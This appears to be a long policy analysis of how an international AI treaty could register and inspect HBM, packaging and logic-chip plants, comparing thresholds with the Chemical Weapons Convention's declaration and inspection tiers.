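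CXMT is going ahead at such low yields because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory. Some buy it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other companies have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%. Samsung has been expanding sales of HBM4, so CXMT is at least a generation behind.

CXMT's low yields make its output of finished stacks a misleading measure of its capacity. If its yield rose to SK Hynix's level, the same machines would produce between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many good stacks. A treaty that required declaration only above a minimum number of stacks could miss a plant that would become important within a year if its yields improved, so any plant able to make HBM should have to be declared.

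Estimates of the total are uncertain, partly because writers confuse the units. In February 2026, AI Frontiers put Chinese HBM output for the year at about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. The calculation assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, and it gives 600,000 only if the 7 million are complete stacks. If they were single dies, eight to a stack, they would supply fewer than 80,000 accelerators.

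Chinese companies also have a large stockpile of HBM. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the United States announced its HBM controls, in addition to the 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024. These 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Even on the generous reading of the 2026 estimate, that is nearly two years of Chinese production. A declaration of plants would not cover this stockpile, so each state would also have to declare the HBM it held when the agreement began.

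### AI chips without HBM

The obvious way to avoid an HBM threshold is to build AI chips without HBM. Companies already make such chips for commercial reasons, mostly for running models rather than training them.

A chip runs a model in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. During decoding, it generates the answer token by token and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Designers have found alternatives to HBM for both stages.

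- **SRAM** is memory built into the logic die itself. It is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire wafer, the WSE-3, with 44 GB of SRAM. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that OpenAI now uses Cerebras for inference. Nvidia took over much of the team behind another SRAM design, from the start-up Groq, in a $20 billion deal, and by August 2026 its Groq 3 LPX accelerator was in full production, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI*.
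- **GDDR** is the memory on gaming cards. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for prefill with 128 GB of GDDR7.
- **LPDDR** is the low-power memory in phones. Qualcomm announced the AI200 in October 2025, with 768 GB of LPDDR on each card.

These alternatives to HBM all have drawbacks. It would take 18 of the RTX 5090's memory chips to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. SRAM is fast enough but holds very little. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs 1,000 GB, which would fill the SRAM of 23 Cerebras wafers but fit in the HBM of four TPU 8i chips. Huxiu lists SRAM's low capacity and high cost among the main obstacles for SRAM-based designs. It also describes Nvidia's plan to pair Groq chips with its Rubin processors, which supply the HBM.

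Leaving aside gaming cards, chips without HBM probably provide a few percent of the world's AI compute, though public figures allow only a rough guess. Of the designs that Peake lists as having won real deployment, those from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon mostly use HBM, while those from Cerebras and Groq do not. The deal that OpenAI and Cerebras announced in January 2026 covered 750 megawatts of computing. By comparison, OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6,000 megawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD is far smaller than Nvidia. The share of compute from chips without HBM is likely to grow because Nvidia now sells one.

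A government trying to stay off a register would care less about cost than Nvidia's customers do, so it might accept chips without HBM. Groq built its first chip on a 14 nm process at GlobalFoundries, with 230 MB of SRAM and no external memory. Holding a model with 70 billion one-byte weights on these chips would be clumsy but possible, and would take about 300 of them. Training without HBM is also possible. Cerebras can keep a model in separate cabinets of ordinary memory and stream it to the wafer one layer at a time. According to The Next Platform, two Chinese supercomputers from 2021 appear to have reached the top class of scientific performance using 14 nm chips and DDR4, a standard server memory. A government could also bond DRAM directly onto an older logic die, which a limit on separate memory stacks would not cover.

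HBM therefore works better as an additional trigger than as a replacement for a threshold on logic fabs. The US presumption about advanced logic chips takes a similar approach, since a package without HBM gets a higher transistor limit but is not exempt. Under a treaty, any plant that made HBM would have to declare, and a logic fab could not avoid declaring by showing that its chips did not use HBM.

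## Telling AI chip packaging from other advanced packaging

A packaging plant combines logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into finished accelerators, so it is the first place in the supply chain where an inspector can count complete AI chips. A treaty could require every plant that does this work to submit a declaration. An inspector could also more easily recognise small logic dies that looked harmless at the fab, because the inspector could see how many go into one package.

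Inspectors could compare the count with other records. If a plant reports making 100,000 accelerators with one logic die and six memory stacks each, it must have received at least 100,000 dies and 600,000 stacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests chain-of-custody records, in which each company documents how it stores and transfers components. The records for logic and memory would come together at the packaging plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, partly because TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging and no rival has comparable scale or yield.

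Phone processors, camera sensors and network equipment also use advanced packaging. Neither the draft by Scher and colleagues nor any other published treaty proposal explains how to tell the packaging in these products from that of AI chips.

### Packaging methods and their other uses

An ordinary package mounts a die on a substrate, a small circuit board whose wiring is too coarse for the thousand or more data connections of an HBM stack.

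One solution is a silicon interposer that lies under all the dies. TSMC calls its version CoWoS-S. According to TSMC's *CoWoS*, the company has produced it since 2012, and the interposer can reach about 2,700 mm². The first products were Xilinx FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Nvidia's first CoWoS product came four years later. TSMC also lists as customers MediaTek, for networking chips, and Fujitsu, for a supercomputer processor.

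A cheaper approach is to use densely wired silicon only where two dies meet. TSMC's CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer, while Intel's EMIB embeds them in the substrate. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator uses CoWoS-L. Intel has used EMIB in its 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors and in FPGAs. The largest Xeon 6 joins three computing dies and two input/output dies, according to SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 8-Channel Granite Rapids as Xeon 6 6700/6500* (2025). AMD is using a similar bridge for its Venice server processors, working with the Taiwanese packaging companies ASE and SPIL (AMD, 2026).

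Redistribution layers use copper wires in a polymer, without silicon. TSMC's CoWoS-R has an interposer made this way, with a minimum wire pitch of 4 µm. TSMC's InFO method instead sets finished dies in moulding compound and builds the wiring directly on top of them. 3D InCites (2020) calls InFO's adoption in the iPhone a major breakthrough for this type of packaging, and TSMC has since extended InFO to car chips.

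An inspector who finds a hybrid-bonded stack of dies cannot tell whether it will end up in a gaming PC or an AI data centre, because TSMC can put such a stack into a conventional, InFO or CoWoS package. TSMC sells hybrid bonding under the name SoIC, and SemiWiki's *TSMC 3D Fabric Wiki* gives a spacing of less than 10 µm between the copper contacts of the stacked dies. AMD uses the technique to stack extra cache memory on desktop and server processors. Sony uses copper-to-copper bonding in phone camera sensors, and the Chinese company YMTC bonds flash memory to its control circuits. AI chips use hybrid bonding too, including AMD's MI300X accelerator, which combines hybrid-bonded dies with a CoWoS interposer and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*.

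Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer that carries the interposers with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a package in 2028 with about 10 large computing dies and 20 HBM stacks. A square interposer for that package would measure nearly 110 mm on each side, so a 300 mm wafer could not hold four. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC is aiming for pilot production on panels in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia as the expected first customer.

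AMD and the packaging company PTI have already qualified a panel-based bridge, which they intend to use in Venice, an ordinary server processor. Venice may therefore use this method before most AI chips do. Panels would also make it harder to report capacity in packaging wafers, as would EMIB, which needs no interposer wafer. A treaty could convert all capacity figures to square metres of finished packages.

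### The CHIPS Act definition

15 CFR 231.107, the CHIPS Act rule that separates legacy chips from newer ones, is the obvious source of existing wording. Under the eCFR text, a chip is not legacy if it uses "advanced three-dimensional (3D) integration packaging". The examples given are directly attaching "one or more die or wafer", through-silicon vias, through-mould vias and "other advanced methods".

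Read literally, the rule covers many products. Stacked-cache processors, bonded camera sensors and YMTC's flash memory all qualify because their makers attach dies or wafers directly to each other. An iPhone processor probably qualifies too, since copper posts through the moulding compound connect it to the memory above. Even mounting a single die on an ordinary substrate arguably counts as directly attaching "one" die, although the officials who wrote the rule cannot have meant that.

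The definition is also unclear about some of the packaging used for AI chips. Any chip with HBM contains through-silicon vias, because the memory does. But Intel's original EMIB joins dies side by side using bridges that have no vias. If a plant used EMIB to join two AI dies without HBM, the rule would cover it only if the bridge counted as another "advanced" method. A state that wanted to keep the plant off the register would say that the bridge did not count.

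Although the broad wording does little harm in a subsidy programme, in a treaty it would add many plants to the register without showing which of them make AI chips. A narrower definition needs measurements. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in December 2024 that controls designed to spare ordinary trade tend to be more complex than broad ones.

### Four measurements of a package

A treaty could count the places for HBM in a package, or measure its interposer, the spacing of its connections or its total silicon. Interposer area usually comes in reticles. One reticle is the largest field that a standard lithography scanner can expose at once, 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². None of these measurements cleanly separates AI chips from other products:

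| Measurement | AI chip | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| HBM sites per package | 8 (Nvidia Rubin) | 4 (Intel Xeon Max) |
| Interposer area | About 4 reticles (Rubin) | No interposer (Xeon Max) |
| Spacing of connections | 45 µm (Intel's EMIB-T, which supports HBM4) | Under 10 µm (AMD processors with stacked cache) |
| Logic silicon per package | About 1,600 mm² (Rubin) | About 1,100 mm² (Nvidia's Vera processor) |

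**HBM sites.** The treaty could set the threshold at five HBM sites per package, counting every space laid out for a memory stack, whether or not the stack works. This would cover Rubin, which has eight sites by SemiAnalysis's count, and AMD's MI455X, which has 12 stacks, while excluding the Xeon Max. But Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's V100 have only four stacks each, so the plants that packaged them would not have to declare. A designer could also stay below the threshold by using fewer, faster stacks, since one HBM4 stack delivers more bandwidth than four HBM2E stacks.

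A threshold of one site is much harder to avoid. Besides the Xeon Max, it would cover some network equipment. According to Cisco, HBM gives a router chip over 100 times as much memory for queued data as the chip itself could hold, and 2.5D packaging connects the two. Broadcom's Jericho4 router chip also uses HBM, to absorb congestion on links between data centres, according to All About Circuits. These products would add few plants to the register, because nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. The technical body could excuse the products from detailed reporting if tests showed that their computing performance was low. The main gap would be AI chips that use no HBM, such as those from Groq and Cerebras.

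**Interposer area.** Notebookcheck reports an interposer area of 3.3 reticles for Nvidia's Blackwell and 4 for Rubin. A threshold of three reticles would cover both but miss the H100, whose dies and memory stacks take up about 1.8 reticles. A threshold of one and a half would cover the H100 but not every earlier AI chip, since TSMC lists a 2019 graphics chip with a deep-learning accelerator and four HBM2 stacks on a one-reticle interposer.

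The larger problem is that a manufacturer can avoid the threshold by removing the interposer. According to Converge Digest, Intel's EMIB-T already supports packages of more than eight reticles (about 6,800 mm²) using only small bridges. Such a package would have an interposer area of zero. Drafters could instead measure the rectangle that encloses all the connected dies, but then large server processors such as the five-die Xeon 6 would probably exceed the threshold too.

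Connection spacing is a poor guide to whether a package is for AI, even though more closely spaced connections can carry more data between dies. The first generation of Intel's EMIB, used in 4th-generation Xeon processors, had a spacing of 55 µm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*. Tom's Hardware gives 45 µm for EMIB-T, which can carry current HBM, and reports that Intel plans to reach 35 and then 25 µm. A threshold of 50 µm or less would cover EMIB-T and exclude first-generation EMIB, but it would also cover AMD's gaming processors, because their stacked cache has connections several times closer together than those of EMIB-T.

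Setting the limit at 10 µm instead would cover the gaming processors but miss accelerators that connect their memory with ordinary solder bumps. Manufacturers could avoid a spacing limit by spreading the connections over a larger area, or by using memory designed for coarser wiring, such as SPHBM4. The treaty would also have to specify which spacing it meant, because the 4 µm figure for CoWoS-R is the distance between wires, and its solder bumps are much farther apart.

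**Total silicon.** Rubin has two logic dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Vera, the ordinary processor that Nvidia sells alongside it, is also large. Wccftech gives 336 billion transistors for Rubin and 227 billion for Vera. If both have the same transistor density, Vera has almost 1,100 mm² of silicon, more than an H100's logic die. Vera also has more transistors than AMD's MI350 accelerators, which have 185 billion according to Converge Digest (2025), but it has no HBM and uses replaceable memory modules.

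Counting memory in the transistor total would widen the gap between Vera and Rubin, because Rubin's HBM adds 2.5 trillion transistors. But in practice, this would be an indirect way of checking for HBM.

A designer can also split one large accelerator between two packages on the same circuit board. Each package then has half the silicon, half the HBM sites and a smaller interposer, but the links between the halves are slower. Nvidia may have made a similar choice for commercial reasons. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that Nvidia had settled on two dies per package for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator, because four would need 7.5 to 8 reticles and lower yields. Analysts cited by Wccftech said the change moves assembly from the package to the board. But Tom's Hardware describes a Rubin Ultra that Nvidia displayed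 with four computing dies, so the final design is uncertain. Either way, a limit on silicon per package would be a weak constraint on a state willing to accept slower links.

The presence of at least one HBM site is the most useful of the four measurements. An inspector can see it in an X-ray, and a company cannot avoid it by splitting the package into smaller ones unless some of them have no HBM. The treaty would still need a physical definition of HBM, such as the bandwidth density limit in US export controls.

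### Capacity in 2026

TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging has grown faster than outsiders expected. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. By July 2026, equipment suppliers expected more than 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. If every wafer carried about 14 interposers of Rubin's size, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 22 million packages a year before losses.

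TrendForce reports a similar range for TSMC, 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 of new capacity at contract packaging companies, which would bring the total close to 200,000. This total does not include Intel's EMIB lines or the Chinese plants that package Huawei's chips, which a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover.

Forecasts for the next two years differ. Eastmoney gives a target of at least 200,000 wafers a month for TSMC in 2027, with optimists expecting 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) expects 260,000 only by 2028. Demand has continued to exceed supply. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. Capacity was still short in September.

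The shortage is spreading the work to more companies, which weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that a few plants are easy to track. If TrendForce's estimate is right, contract packagers will have over a quarter of the capacity it counts. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to Amkor, a packaging company, and UMC, a foundry best known for older chips. An interposer needs wiring but no transistors, so a fab like UMC's can make one with equipment that no process-node threshold would cover. The plant that attaches the memory should therefore have to declare its capacity, wherever its interposers come from.

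CoWoS wafers are also becoming a less reliable measure of AI chip output. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take a larger share of CoWoS capacity in 2027, as AI agents increase demand for ordinary processors. A treaty body that counted every CoWoS wafer as AI production would overstate AI chip output by more each year.

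### Converting a commercial line

How quickly a plant could switch to AI chips depends on its existing equipment. A line that already joins server or router dies on interposers or bridges has most of the machines it needs. The plant would still have to obtain HBM and interposers for the new design and test the packages' reliability. No public source gives a time for this, but a few months seems plausible for a company with an AI chip design ready to package.

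A conventional packaging plant would have to buy equipment before it could package AI chips. According to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver it. The plant would then have to install and test the equipment, so the whole process would probably take at least a year. Intel's EMIB method might shorten the work somewhat. Intel (2025) describes it as a standard assembly process except for how the substrate is made. If a plant could buy substrates with the bridges already inside, it would not need an interposer line, but it would need machines that can place dies accurately enough.

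Starting with only a building takes longer. TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux in August 2024 and planned to begin small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025, about 16 months later. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports a target of 2029 for a site in Arizona, roughly three years after TSMC presented the plan. A state under export controls would probably take longer on each of these routes unless it had stockpiled the machines.

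Because a server-processor line could convert within months, a register limited to plants that already attach HBM would leave out much of the capacity that a state could use after leaving an agreement. The following wording, which does not come from any treaty proposal, would cover both kinds of plant:

1. A plant that attaches one or more HBM stacks to a package containing a logic die shall declare its capacity and report its finished packages by model.
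2. A plant that joins logic dies side by side through a silicon interposer, a silicon bridge or a fine redistribution layer shall declare its location and installed capacity, even if none of its products contains HBM.
3. A plant of the second kind shall notify the technical body before it first attaches HBM, and when it orders equipment for doing so.

The second clause excludes camera sensors and flash memory, whose makers bond whole wafers face to face and could not use that process to place HBM beside a processor. "Fine" needs a numerical limit well above the 4 µm minimum for CoWoS-R, or a manufacturer could avoid declaring by making the wires slightly wider. Some phone-chip plants might then have to declare, but only their location and capacity. The notice of equipment orders matters most for plants that lack the necessary machines, because at current delivery times it would give other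 states at least seven months' warning.

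## The case for quantity tiers on the chemical weapons model

The argument for quantity tiers is that a plant's duties should rise with both the sensitivity of its products and the amount it makes. A rule based only on technology would treat a workshop that assembles ten accelerators a year for a university the same as TSMC.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has used quantity tiers since 1997. It bans chemical weapons in 193 states, but industry needs many of the same ingredients for plastics, inks and medicines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore collects declarations from ordinary chemical plants and inspects some of them. No published AI treaty proposal applies this scheme to chip plants, so a chip version has to start from the Convention's text.

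### The Convention's quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and has a fourth category for plants that make other organic chemicals. Its Verification Annex sets an annual quantity above which a state must declare a plant, and usually a higher quantity above which the plant is open to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Gap |
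|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g | None |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 10 times |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 10 times |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 10 times |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 times |
| Unlisted organics with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 times |
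| Other unlisted organics | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |

*Thresholds*, by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), says that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, but that ratio holds only for Schedule 2.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Every declared facility is open to inspection and monitoring with instruments. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine have no duties, but this exemption does not cover work on protection against chemical weapons.

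Schedule 2 includes precursors with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* counts what a plant made, processed or consumed in any of the past three years, as well as what it expects to handle next year, so a plant can't leave the register by pausing for a year. On their first visit, inspectors assess how risky the plant is, including how easily it could convert to making toxic chemicals, which helps determine how often they return.

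Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Under the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the OPCW picks sites at random, with some weight for geography and risk. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours, compared with two days' notice and up to 96 hours for Schedule 2.

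The last category covers most other carbon compounds. The *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* requires plants that make them to declare little more than their name, location, main activities and approximate output. The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, presumably because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements.

### How many plants the OPCW inspects

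In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) gives the number of sites in each category. Dividing the number of inspectable sites by the number of inspections that year gives the time between visits to a typical site at that rate.

| Category | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
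| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

The higher quantity threshold for inspection exempts half the Schedule 2 sites, but these are only 8% of all declared sites. Most chemical plants go years without a visit mainly because the OPCW has few inspectors and chooses sites at random, not because of the inspection thresholds.

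The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year during the pandemic. The OPCW (2025) has since approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) maintains that 241 would restore the old level rather than increase it. The 2027 budget was preliminary, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a further Executive Council decision on it from October 2026.

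Inspectors mostly find paperwork problems. In 2024 the OPCW asked for more information in declarations after 108 of its 200 inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Because of incorrect declarations, inspectors also visited three organic chemical plants that were not inspectable.

### The dispute over ordinary chemical plants

Plants making unlisted organic chemicals account for 84% of declared sites and took up just over half of the inspectors' working days at industrial sites in 2024. Governments have argued for years about whether these plants deserve that much attention. Some want inspections to follow the order of the schedules, with most visits going to plants that handle listed chemicals. Others reply that a small plant with flexible equipment may be easier to convert to making nerve agents than a huge plant built to make one Schedule 3 chemical.

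The US rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* similarly use declarations to identify plants "capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors". The negotiators seem to have been unsure about this category, since they delayed its inspections until the fourth year of the Convention and ordered a review of the rules once there was some experience with them. Consultations on how to select these sites were still going on in 2024.

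A chip treaty would face the same dispute over fabs that make phone processors. Under the Convention, the disputed chemical plants have to declare very little information, and inspectors rarely visit them. When inspectors do visit, they mainly check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors at a phone-chip fab could similarly look for undeclared AI dies without auditing everything the fab makes.

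### A specimen scheme for chips

The following table adapts the Convention's structure. Its quantities illustrate how such a scheme would work and do not come from any treaty proposal.

| Product | Chemical parallel | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished packages with a logic die and HBM | Schedule 1 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents | Report output by model; regular inspection of every plant |
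| HBM stacks, and logic dies for AI accelerators | Schedule 2 | Parts for 16 H100s | Parts for 160 H100s | Report output; inspection frequency depends on risk |
| 2.5D packages of logic dies without HBM | Schedule 3 | 100 packaging wafers | 1,000 packaging wafers | Declare installed capacity; random inspection |
| Other logic wafers at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors | Other organic plants | 1,000 wafer starts | 10,000 wafer starts | Declare location and installed capacity; short, random checks for AI dies |

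"Parts for 16 H100s" means 16 logic dies or 96 memory stacks. A plant that makes several of these products would have to meet the duties for each.

The scheme could also borrow the Convention's use of ranges. Sites making ordinary organic chemicals report their output as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. A range such as 10,000 to 30,000 wafer starts a month would keep TSMC's average wafer price secret. But a fab could increase its starts from 10,000 to 30,000 unnoticed, and the extra 20,000 wafers a month are enough for 840,000 working dies the size of the H100's. It would be safer to give the treaty's technical body the exact figure and other states only the range.

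The Convention's timetable is too slow for chips. Annual declarations are due 90 days after the end of the year, so a state can report January's production almost 15 months later. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states with declarable activities had filed their 2024 declarations by March 2026, 21 of them after the deadline. The plants in the first two rows of the table should probably report every quarter.

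A chip agreement would also have to drop the limit on inspections per country. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals together, a state has to accept at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its number of declared sites, up to a total of 20 inspections. A state with 20 chip plants would receive at most four visits a year, or one per plant every five years. The limit spreads the burden among countries with hundreds of chemical plants, but advanced chips are made in only a few places, and inspectors need to go there.

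### Sixteen H100s and one wafer

The harder problem is the size of the quantities. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The figure fits the training limits in their draft fairly well. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For 16 of them to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft bans training, would take

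10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

At a 70% yield, a leading-edge wafer produces about 42 working H100-size dies, enough logic for more than two clusters at that limit. Even a wafer of A100s would provide about 13 H100-equivalents, so two of those wafers would exceed the limit.

Fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25. At a 70% yield, one box holds the logic dies for about 65 of these clusters. A fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month begins a wafer every 105 seconds. If it made only AI dies, it would pass the specimen scheme's declaration threshold for logic dies in under a minute and the inspection threshold in about seven minutes. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds, which exempts half the Schedule 2 sites from inspection, would therefore not exempt any working production line.

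The draft's limits are unusually strict, but a looser agreement would have much the same problem. If it banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, about 8,000 H100s could complete a banned run in a year. Their logic dies would come from roughly 190 wafers, which the same fab starts in less than six hours.

For plants making ordinary chips, the thresholds in the specimen table are too high. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a year, which is tiny by commercial standards, would not have to declare. If its owner switched to AI chips and could get enough memory and packaging, those wafers would provide about 42,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 500 runs of 10²⁴ operations in a year. A safe threshold would have to be lower than a single wafer.

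Defenders of the chemical model could say that the Convention accepts this kind of risk too, since a plant can make 29 tonnes of phosgene a year without appearing on the register. But a military using phosgene on a large scale would need much more than that, and many chemical plants are small enough for the threshold to exempt them. Even the smallest commercial advanced fab makes far more than an agreement like the MIRI draft could exempt.

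A chip regime would also have less need for exemptions, because it would have fewer sites to inspect. The OPCW has more than 5,000 inspectable sites, whereas fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips below 14 nm in 2023. With 200 inspections a year, a chip inspectorate could visit each of those fabs eight times a year. Memory, packaging and older logic plants would lengthen the list, and a fab inspection may take more work than a chemical one. Still, the OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is about €33 million, small compared with the cost of a modern fab.

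### Exempting research lines and plants without HBM

Minimum quantities could still exempt research lines from declaration. Research centres such as imec in Belgium run test wafers at advanced nodes, many of which go through only part of the process and never become working chips. If a research line had to report each experiment, it would expose its work, and inspectors would learn little about AI compute.

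The Convention's exemption for small laboratories depends on both quantity and purpose, and a chip exemption should too. It could cover lines that sell no chips and finish only a handful of wafers containing whole processors each year. Unfinished test wafers would not count toward that limit. The state would still declare the line's location and machines, because a research line able to start 1,000 wafers a month could, in principle, make the logic for about half a million H100-equivalents a year.

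Limiting the equipment is another option. A state's main Schedule 1 facility may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, which restricts what the facility can make regardless of its operators' intentions. Lithography machines don't come in a similarly harmless size. An EUV scanner can expose well over 100 wafers an hour. If each wafer needed 20 exposures, one scanner could still supply five finished wafers an hour, enough for about 210 working H100-sized dies.

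A logic fab in a country with no supply of HBM is a better case for leniency. A country that can obtain only 1,000 memory stacks a year can build at most 166 accelerators with six stacks each, however many wafers it starts. The Convention's negotiators used phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine to identify the riskier plants in a very large category, and access to HBM could be used to identify the riskier logic fabs. A fab without that access would declare its capacity but receive no routine inspections.

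That exemption would have to end when the country ordered HBM or began building a plant to make it. It should not cover any fab making AI chips that work without HBM, such as Groq's. The country would also have to declare the exempt fab's stock of unpackaged dies.

### Splitting production between plants

Any minimum quantity gives a company a reason to divide its production. The Convention partly deals with this by counting whole sites, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines by location and common control. The wording of the Schedule 2 rule could allow a company to compare each plant with the threshold separately, but British guidance, in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), adds the plants' quantities together. In one example, three plants on a site make 20, 25 and 15 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold. The total is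 60 kg, so the company doesn't have to declare any of them. If the total exceeded 100 kg, each plant would need its own entry in the declaration.

This doesn't stop a company from making 90 kg at each of five separate sites. As a partial check, every state must also declare its national production, imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with the trade figures broken down by country. A total much larger than the output of the declared sites would be a reason to ask about undeclared ones, provided the government also collects figures from small sites. States don't have to declare such national totals for unlisted organic chemicals.

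Trade figures are a noisy check. The OPCW reported discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that exceeded the declaration threshold in the 2023 declarations. With that many discrepancies, a real diversion would be easy to overlook. HBM should be easier to track because so few companies make it, and a treaty could require serial numbers on the stacks.

Splitting a leading-edge fab into many tiny ones would be extremely expensive, since each would need its own set of machines. Packaging is easier to divide. Under the specimen scheme, 63 workshops could each assemble up to 16 H100-class accelerators a year, about 1,000 in all, without declaring. If the threshold were raised to 160, seven workshops would be enough.

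A chip treaty could prevent this by applying the threshold to a country's total production, much as the Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals applies to the whole state. Once a country's plants together made more than 16 H100-equivalents a year, every plant that packaged AI chips would have to declare, however small its share. A country with any real AI chip industry would then have no exempt packaging plants.

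Undeclared workshops would still need memory. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs records for imports of critical components that far exceed the needs of a region's declared facilities. Checking HBM imports this way could reveal packaging plants missing from the register. But they also list local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks, so the method will become less useful in China as CXMT makes more of its own HBM.

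## Whether fabs without EUV can make enough AI compute to matter

China's chipmakers make AI chips without any EUV scanners, so they are the main test case for a narrow declaration threshold, such as EUV or 5 nm. Either threshold would exempt China's entire AI chip industry. That would be safe if the industry could make only a trivial amount of AI compute, but not if it could make a lot.

Under an agreement that capped or halted AI chip production, an exempt fab's output would matter if it could supply enough chips to break the agreement. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, more than 16 H100-equivalents in one unmonitored place would be enough. Export-control analysts usually compare Huawei with Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That comparison would be less relevant under such an agreement, because it would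 remove most of Nvidia's output.

### Double and quadruple patterning

A single DUV exposure cannot print lines that repeat more often than about every 71 nm, and production processes usually stay closer to 80 nm. One way past this limit is to split the pattern between two masks. To make lines that repeat every 50 nm, a fab would:

1. expose a mask containing every second line, so that the lines are 100 nm apart
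2. etch those lines into a hard protective layer
3. coat the wafer again and expose a second mask, shifted by 50 nm, with the missing lines
4. etch again, then transfer the full pattern to the material below

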